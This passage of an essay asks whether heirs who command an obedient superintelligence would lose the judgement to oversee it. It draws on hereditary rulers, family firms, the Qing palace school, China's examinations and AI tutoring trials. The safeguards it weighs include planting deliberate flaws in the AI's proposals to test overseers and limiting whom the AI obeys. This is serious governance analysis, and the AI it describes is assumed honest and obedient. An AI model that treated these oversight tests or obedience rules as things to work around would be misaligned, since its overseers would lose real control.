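Suppose *B* is 10 and *c* is 3. If *q* is 0.6, governing well gains the leader 4, which is more than *c*. If *q* is 0.8, it gains only 2, so the leader won't govern well.

The commanders of an obedient superintelligence might have no such motive. If the superintelligence obeys the legal heir regardless of what the parent did, *q* is 1 and the left-hand side is zero. A council that could disinherit a commander's children would restore the motive. But this would only make commanders try harder to judge well, and those who had never studied rivers might still order the wrong dam.

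Besley and Reynal-Querol warn against reading their correlation as cause and effect. They also found that hereditary rule was more likely to end after poor growth, so the families still in power were partly those that had already done well. The study is still useful evidence against the idea that inherited power always means bad government. An heir who knows less than a rival may govern better if he cares what happens after he is gone.

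### Heirs to firms

Businesses provide cleaner evidence, because many more of them change hands and their results are easier to measure. In *Inside the Family Firm* (2006), Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues studied 5,334 changes of chief executive at Danish companies between 1994 and 2002. A family might keep running a struggling firm because nobody else wants to, so comparing family successors directly with outsiders would be misleading. They instead compared firms by the sex of the departing chief's first child. Relatives took over in 39% of cases if that child was a boy, but in only 29.4% if it was a girl. The two groups of firms were otherwise much alike, so a later difference in profits would probably be due to the extra family successions.

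They found that handing the firm to a relative lowered operating profit by at least four percentage points of the firm's assets. The sex of the first child changes who takes over in only about one firm in ten, so a four-point loss in each of those firms produces an average gap of about 0.4 points between firms where the first child was a boy and firms where it was a girl. The loss was greatest in fast-growing industries, in industries with highly skilled workers and in relatively large firms. It was not statistically significant in industries where families usually keep control. If running a country is more like running a firm in a fast-growing industry, mediocre heirs would do the most harm when conditions were changing fast.

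These heirs had often grown up close to the firm, but that was evidently not enough for them to match outsiders. Some business scholars had expected them to do better because they would know things about the company that are hard to learn from outside. The outsiders were more likely to have been to college and to have run a company before, so the gap could come from experience as much as from talent.

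Pérez-González (2006), in *Inherited Control and Firm Performance*, found something similar for successions in the United States. Firms run by relatives of the previous chief, the founder or a large shareholder were less profitable than firms that promoted someone unrelated. The shortfall was mostly at firms whose heirs had not attended a selective college. This suggests that inheriting a firm is not damaging in itself, though it doesn't show whether the ability that selective colleges screen for or the teaching they provide made the difference. Large Japanese companies may be another example. Japanese business families have often adopted a promising adult as heir, and among listed companies after the Second World War, those run by heirs did better than similar ones run by professional managers.

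### Four causes

Heirs could have governed badly for at least four reasons. A sheltered upbringing may have left them expecting obedience and caring little about the consequences, much like Wells's Eloi. Nobody had selected them for ability, some were inbred, and some had never practised governing or any of the work they gave orders about. Only the first and last reasons directly support premise (3), and most of the cases involve a mix of the four.

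| Case | Sheltered upbringing | No selection for ability | Inbreeding | Little practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman sultans after about 1600 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Inbred European monarchs | varied | yes | yes | varied |
| Heirs to Danish firms | unclear | mostly | no | less than outsiders |
| Later commanders | yes | depends on how they choose successors | avoidable | yes, except at giving orders |

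Inbreeding is the easiest cause to set aside. The sultans' mothers were nearly all enslaved women from outside the dynasty, so inbreeding can't explain the failures of Mustafa or Ibrahim. Commanders need not worry about it either, because an honest superintelligence would warn them of the danger to their children's health. Six historians told Ottinger and Voigtländer that they knew of no evidence that European nobles understood that danger.

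Selection is much harder to separate from practice. A prince who won the Ottoman throne by fighting his brothers had shown some ability, as well as ruthlessness, while succession by the oldest surviving prince required neither. The last two sultans before the change, Murad III and Mehmed III, each governed Manisa for about twelve years but did not have to fight for the throne, because their brothers were in the palace. Historians rank both well below Selim I and Suleiman. This suggests that the contest mattered as well as the training, but two sultans are very little evidence, and the empire they inherited was also harder to expand.

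The Roman emperor Commodus was also trained to rule but not selected for it. Each of the four emperors before him came to power through adoption as an adult or near-adult, but Commodus was the son of his predecessor, Marcus Aurelius. He had excellent teachers, and his father made him co-emperor at fifteen and took him on campaign. He became one of Rome's most notorious rulers, although the main accounts of his reign come from writers who hated him. If those accounts are even roughly right, neither good teachers nor working beside an experienced ruler guarantees a good heir. His case doesn't settle whether schooling could still help most commanders.

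None of these cases isolates the effect of lack of practice. That would require two groups of heirs with the same talents and the same route to power, only one of which had learned to govern. The Ottoman record comes closest, and it fits premise (3), but the confined princes also suffered isolation, idleness and often the fear of execution. A commander's child who had friends, travelled freely and argued about politics at dinner would have had a far better education in human affairs than a confined prince, even if neither had run a province.

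### Fallible servants and real consequences

Even perfect evidence about heirs would not apply directly to the commanders of an obedient superintelligence, because rulers depended on human servants, who made mistakes and had interests of their own. A large part of a king's job was to decide which minister was lying, which general was incompetent and which cousin was plotting. Carlos II failed at this task, which came before deciding what Spain should do. Commanders with a competent and honest servant would not need this skill, so they would avoid some of the harm that weak monarchs did.

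Human servants also covered for weak rulers. A grand vizier could run the empire while the sultan neglected it, and officials could quietly ignore a foolish decree. We therefore cannot tell from the surviving record how bad the orders of sultans like Mustafa or Ibrahim would have been if a perfect servant had carried out every one.

Rulers also suffered from their own mistakes. A king who started the wrong war could lose territory or be killed, and an heir who mismanaged a firm could go bankrupt. Some learned from this, and the rest eventually lost power, as Ibrahim did. The servant would protect the commanders from rebels and creditors if they ordered it to. They could also live comfortably while other people suffered from their bad policies. An honest servant would report that harm in full, but commanders who read about a famine would not have to fear a revolt over it, as a king would.

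The most important difference for premise (4) is that royal families always ruled societies whose people still had practical knowledge. Even an incapable Habsburg ruled over engineers, judges and tax collectors who had learned their trades from the previous generation. An heir who wanted to understand a canal could talk to someone who had dug one. By the fifth generation of commanders, an heir could ask only the superintelligence, because no living person would have dug a canal.

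## Ways to keep commanders competent

An heir who could ask only the superintelligence about canals would still have a better teacher than any prince in history. Premise (5) is that no safeguard commanders will actually keep up can prevent them from losing their judgement. There is decent evidence about which safeguards work, but much less about which ones people would maintain for centuries without being forced to.

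### Lessons from the servant

The simplest safeguard is for the superintelligence to teach young commanders. It could give each one a course on rivers, hospitals and budgets, and find out exactly what they had misunderstood. Present-day AI can already do a little of this. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports a randomised trial that Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues ran in a Harvard physics course in 2023. In consecutive weeks, 194 students had one lesson in class with an instructor and another at home with an AI tutor, which followed teaching instructions written by the researchers. According to preliminary figures in the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), students averaged 4.4 on a test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, which means they gained about twice as much from the AI lesson,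 even though the course already had a reputation for good teaching.

In a larger study, *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people an hour of AI tutoring, an hour with an expert human tutor, or no tutoring, then tested them on questions like those in the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate schools. People with an AI tutor improved about as much as people with a human one, and by one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27 than people with no tutoring. The study comes from a company, Handshake AI, and like the Harvard trial it tested people straight after the lesson.

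Commanders would need to remember for decades what they learned, and the evidence is mixed on how long the gains from studying with AI last. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without access to ordinary chatbots. The students with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test that day and 5.1 points higher a week later, so about 76% of the gain remained. But when Barcaui gave 120 Brazilian students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, those who had used ChatGPT did worse, averaging 5.75 out of 10 compared with 6.85 for the others, according to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch*.

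The students may have used the AI differently. Contractor and Reyes found that the test gains lasted among students who mainly asked it to explain things, while those who had it write for them produced better essays only while they had access to it. The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach* (2026) concludes that AI tutors can teach, but that there is far less evidence for lasting, transferable learning than for short-term results. A superintelligence would presumably teach much better than any of these systems. If someone told it to, it could also refuse to do the pupil's exercises, as the tutor in Bastani's mathematics trial did.

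### Practice without help

Lessons alone may not be enough, since Bainbridge thought people retain little from instruction without practical exercises. Airline pilots who spend most of a flight watching the autopilot can get too little practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that continuous use of automation could leave pilots less able to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand at times, for example when their workload was low.

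Recent practice seems to preserve this skill. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. But the FAA's advice was voluntary. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the FAA was not well positioned to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, and few of the pilots in Casner's study practised it.

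Commanders would need to practise predicting what their orders will do. This is closer to the thinking skills that Casner's pilots had lost than to the aircraft-handling skills they had kept. The superintelligence could simulate a country, let a commander govern it without advice, and show the next thirty years in an afternoon. Commanders would then get prompt feedback, which real reservoirs and pension systems don't provide.

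The psychologist Dietrich Dörner ran cruder simulations of this kind, which he described in *The Logic of Failure* (1989). In one, twelve people had dictatorial power over an imaginary region of East Africa. Most improved its farming and medicine, the population grew, and famine followed. In another, some players drilled wells until the groundwater ran out. Experienced executives did better than students, which suggests that practice carries over to unfamiliar subjects. But people who become executives may have been better at making decisions from the start. Dörner's team also taught some players about complex systems before they governed a simulated town. These players thought the lessons had helped, but did no better than the others.

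Commanders may treat a simulation as a game because their mistakes in it harm nobody. Airline pilots take simulators seriously because a pilot who fails the test cannot fly. Governments face no such test, and they sometimes run an exercise and then ignore its findings. In 2016 British ministers and officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the official report concluded that the country's preparations were not sufficient for a severe one. Much of the work it recommended was still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. Simulations for commanders would probably need similar consequences to those for pilots, such as losing a vote on the council after a poor performance.

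### Examinations instead of inheritance

Commanders could go further and make an examination the only route to power. China chose many of its officials by examination from about 600 until 1905, with some interruptions. From the Song dynasty onwards, clerks recopied the candidates' papers so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting. Under the Ming and Qing dynasties, candidates had to pass several rounds, and only about one or two in a hundred passed the provincial one. The historian Ping-ti Ho (1962) found that about three in ten holders of the highest degree came from families with no degree-holder in the previous three generations. Later historians objected that he had not counted uncles and other relatives who could have helped the candidates.

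Imperial China's civil service examinations selected for memory, good prose, persistence and a thorough knowledge of the Confucian classics, but much less for administrative skill. A new county magistrate had to try lawsuits and collect taxes, for which his studies had hardly prepared him, so he hired private secretaries who specialised in law or taxation. Commanders would rely on the superintelligence in a similar way, though it would be a much more capable adviser. This arrangement governed an enormous country for centuries, which is some evidence that generalists with expert advisers can cope. But the examinations selected only officials, and the real commander was the emperor.

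Examinations also encourage people to study whatever earns marks. Candidates in China's imperial examinations memorised model essays, and the seventeenth-century scholar Gu Yanwu thought that the standard essay form had done more harm than the burning of books. Judgement may be especially hard to mark, because a marking scheme is a set of rules, and Wood and Rebera argue that practical judgement responds to features of a situation that nobody can write into rules.

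Even a poor test might still be better than inheritance. Suppose that examination scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with good judgement. People in the top 1% of scores would be 2.67 standard deviations above average on the examination, so their expected judgement would be

0.3 × 2.67 ≈ 0.8

standard deviations above average. That is a large difference, given that Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a ruler's ability strongly affected how well the state did. Guo Xu (2018) found something comparable among governors of British colonies. During the period of patronage, governors with connections to their superior in London got better posts, then raised less revenue and invested less. These differences disappeared after Britain ended patronage appointments.

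Selection can only find the best of the people available. If nobody under the superintelligence has learned to think about public affairs, even the top 1% will not be very good at it. An examination would also help with this, because anyone who wanted power would have a reason to study.

### Schooling heirs for rule

Commanders may want their own children to succeed them, as most rulers have. The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, combined hereditary rule with demanding schooling. Princes started lessons at about five or six and had only a few days off a year. They studied the Chinese classics and history, Manchu and Mongolian, riding and archery. Zhao Yi, an eighteenth-century official who worked night shifts in the palace, described seeing the princes' lantern as they went to the schoolroom before dawn. Some princes also did government work. Yinzhen inspected river defences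 and granaries for his father before he became the Yongzheng emperor in 1722.

Yongzheng and his son, the Qianlong emperor, were both hard-working and capable. But schooling did not make every prince fit to rule. The Kangxi emperor educated his chosen heir, Yinreng, with great care, then deposed him twice for his conduct. Yongzheng later began a system in which the emperor secretly chose his successor from among his sons. Later emperors were therefore selected as well as schooled, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

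The curriculum also left out things that nobody yet knew would matter. In 1842, more than two years into a war with Britain, the Daoguang emperor, who had been through the palace school, told his officials to ask British captives how big their country was, whether it bordered Russia and whether a land route connected it with Xinjiang. An honest superintelligence could have answered these questions in a minute and revised the syllabus years earlier, so this failure is less worrying for commanders than Yinreng's.

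The palace school gives more reason to hope that such an education can last. The dynasty kept up demanding schooling for generations of boys who would never have to earn a living. But its emperors had strong reasons to do so, since they belonged to a small conquering people who feared losing their language and military skills, and a weak emperor might lose the empire. Commanders whose power was completely secure would have no such fear.

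### Decisions kept for people

Commanders could get regular practice if some real decisions were off limits to the servant. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes requiring people to deliberate over some high-impact choices themselves, without letting an AI's recommendation settle them. Sahoo accepts that people would not decide better than the AI and that decisions would be slower, but wants to preserve human deliberation because it "atrophies through disuse".

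Sahoo supports this with a model in which human capacity to make decisions changes each year according to

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*),

where *D* is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and *U* is 1 if people leave their capacity unused and 0 if they don't. If people delegated everything and practised nothing, they would lose 17% a year and have about 3.5% of their capacity left after 18 years. If they delegated half of all decisions and kept in practice on the rest, they would have about 48% left.

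In Sahoo's simulations, capacity falls past the point of recovery after 18 ± 3 years without intervention. Standard measures, such as formal channels for challenging an AI's decisions, delay this to 25 ± 4 years, and protected budgets for long-term institutions delay it to 38 ± 5 years. A full set of reforms delays it beyond the usual policy horizon, and capacity starts to recover. Sahoo simulates reserved deliberation only as part of this full set, together with the protected budgets, public forums on values, and barriers between economic, political and cultural systems, so its separate effect can't be estimated from these results.

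These figures depend on two rates of decline that Sahoo assumed rather than measured, choosing them from ranges in earlier literature. One of the sources cited for the loss of cognitive skill is a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. With lower rates the point of no return comes after 40 to 50 years, and with higher rates after 8 to 12. The equation also has no term for learning, so capacity can never rise, and the recovery under the full set of reforms must come from some further assumption.

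A more basic drawback of reserving decisions is that the commander's practice harms other people. If the servant would have chosen a better hospital plan, some patients will die so that the commander can practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a technique that would avoid most of this harm, in which people record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. A commander could think a plan through, write down what he would order and what he expects to happen, and only then read the servant's advice and change his mind if he wants to. He would get practice without denying patients the better plan. He might put in less effort if he knew better advice was coming, so it would help if the rest of the council could read what he wrote.

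### Smaller and reversible orders

The safeguards so far are meant to raise commanders' competence, but commanders could also give orders that require less of it. They could try a policy in one district first, spread a change over decades, prefer plans the servant can undo, and let every standing order lapse unless somebody renews it. A trial also lets commanders compare results. If one district gets new embankments and its neighbour does not, even a commander who knows little about rivers can see which has the better harvests.

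The earlier toy calculation can be extended to show how much this might help. With 1 unit of good from a good order, 5 units of harm from a bad one and 10% of orders bad, the servant's average result was 0.40. Suppose the commander now tries each order in a twentieth of the country first. The delay costs a tenth of the benefit of good orders. A bad order does 0.25 units of harm during the trial, and the full 5 only if the commander fails to see that it has gone badly. If he recognises 80% of the failures, the average result per order is

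0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 5) = 0.69,

which is much better than 0.40. If he recognises only 20%, the result is about 0.41, so the trial gains him almost nothing. Reversible orders reduce how much a commander has to foresee, but he still has to know a bad result when he sees one.

Some effects are also too slow for a trial. A delta takes a century to sink, and a change in how children treat their parents may not show for a generation. Small orders can also add up to a large one that nobody considered. The economist Alfred Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions" in 1966. His example was the railway to Ithaca, New York, which closed because travellers chose the car, bus or plane trip by trip. They might have paid to keep the line if asked. Narrow orders also leave the servant little room to correct a commander's mistakes, but it could at least warn him regularly about what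 his small orders were adding up to.

### Why anyone would keep learning

A commander who never studied would suffer no obvious penalty, and experience with AI tutors suggests that many people make little use of a good teacher even when they have one. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-school-year trial in which children at 18 Tennessee middle schools who were behind in mathematics practised with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches pupils and withholds answers. Nearly all of the pupils whose use the researchers tracked tried it at least once, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The pupils' scores rose slightly, by about as much as would be expected from the same practice software without AI.

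Supervision may matter more than the quality of the teacher. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students rushed through mathematics problems that AI could solve, but only when nobody was monitoring them, and they later remembered less of that material. But commanders are the people least likely to be supervised.

Some people keep learning from machines that are far better than they are. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed millions of moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had barely changed for decades, then improved markedly after an AI system beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017. Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings. The players still competed against each other without AI help, and they still cared who won.

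Commanders could copy that arrangement by competing with one another for office or for influence on the council. China's examinations lasted some 1,300 years partly because a degree brought a family office, tax privileges and prestige, so even people who didn't love learning had reason to study. This is fairly strong evidence that people can maintain such institutions for a long time. But the examinations also gave emperors capable officials, which the commanders of a superintelligence wouldn't need. Some commanders might also prefer not to face well-trained rivals.

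### Who sets the examination

The superintelligence would know far more than any human examiner, so it would be the natural choice to write and grade the commanders' exams. This is harmless for questions of fact, because the superintelligence is honest. But it has no right answer to grade against when the question is how much a village matters compared with cheaper electricity. If it graded commanders on their values, it would in effect decide who ruled and what they wanted.

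A selection test could check whether candidates for command understand the consequences of what they want. A candidate might govern a simulated country, say in advance how likely various results are, and lose marks for confident mistakes. Of the claims a candidate gives a 90% chance, such as that a dam will pay for itself within thirty years, about nine in ten should come true. The test would show whether a candidate's orders are likely to produce what the candidate intends, but not whether the candidate has good values. The commanders would still have to decide what counts as a pass, and the first generation is better placed to do that than later ones.

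Testing could continue after a commander takes office. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors in an AI's work to see whether the person overseeing it notices. The servant could occasionally propose a plan with a serious flaw, then reveal the flaw after the commander's verdict but before the plan was carried out. The commander would have to agree to such tests beforehand, since an honest servant would not otherwise present a plan it knew was bad.

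### Mistakes that the servant prevents

An adviser that warns commanders about every mistake also stops them from making any. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that help is most useful when someone has made a mistake. More than 6,000 pupils practised mathematics with or without an AI tutor, and some had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. After a mistake, pupils with the tutor spent longer on their next attempt and were more likely to get it right. On a test a week later, the tutor raised scores on the material practised first by about three percentage points, but only among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, and the difference was only marginally significant. The rule seems to have mattered because pupils had to solve the next problem themselves.

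The servant could treat commanders in the same way by withholding its warnings until they had committed to an answer. They would then discover their mistakes before anyone was harmed. It could also let them make small mistakes with real consequences. A young commander might manage a farm, or a town whose residents had volunteered and could leave at any time, and the servant would step in only to prevent serious harm. She would see the people she had disappointed, which a simulation might not convey as well. Ottoman princes got similar practice in their provinces, though the people there had not volunteered.

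### Whether later commanders would repeal the rules

Every safeguard described here is a standing order, so a later generation could cancel it. A generation with weaker judgment would have more need of training but be less able to see why. Sahoo argues that procedures meant to protect human control require the capacity that people are losing, and become useless by the time they are most needed.

A safeguard may not survive even if each generation is quite likely to keep it. If every generation has a 10% chance of repealing the training rules and nobody ever restores them, the rules have a 35% chance of lasting ten generations. If repeal required two consecutive generations to agree, the chance would rise to 92%. But this assumes the generations decide independently, and parents who had voted against training would probably bring up children who thought it pointless.

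The record of laws that expire automatically is not very encouraging. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed "sunset" laws, which closed government agencies unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended these laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and rarely closed anything important. The legislators who gave up this routine check were no less competent than their predecessors.

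The first commanders could try to keep their successors competent by ordering the superintelligence to insist on training them. If this is an ordinary order, the superintelligence can only remind, explain and object, and a later commander who is tired of the lessons could cancel them. The first commanders could add that nobody may cancel the training without hearing the superintelligence's reasons and waiting a year, but a later commander could cancel that condition too. No earlier order can bind later commanders as long as the superintelligence obeys whoever is currently in command.

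To make the rule last, the first generation would have to change whom the servant obeys. They could tell it to take orders only from people who had passed the examination. The servant would still be completely obedient, but an untrained heir would not be one of its commanders and so could not countermand anything. If an epidemic killed everyone who had passed, the servant could keep following its existing orders and teach the survivors until some of them qualified. With such a good teacher, this might take only a few years.

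This would probably work, but it has serious drawbacks. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", and argued that every law should expire after 19 years. The political theorist Jon Elster pointed out in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast, but constitutions often bind people other than those who wrote them. Here the first generation would be binding its descendants, who might have good reasons to object. If the examination rewarded the wrong things, as Gu Yanwu thought China's did, nobody could replace it without first passing it. The people it excluded would also have no power over the servant, however badly the qualified commanders treated them.

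The first generation could let qualified commanders amend the examination so they could correct its mistakes. But a commander whose son was about to fail could then make it easier. If each generation lowered the standard by 5%, it would fall to about 60% of its original level after ten generations, even though every commander had passed. The servant would truthfully report each reduction and its likely effects, but the qualified commanders would have to care enough to stop lowering the standard.
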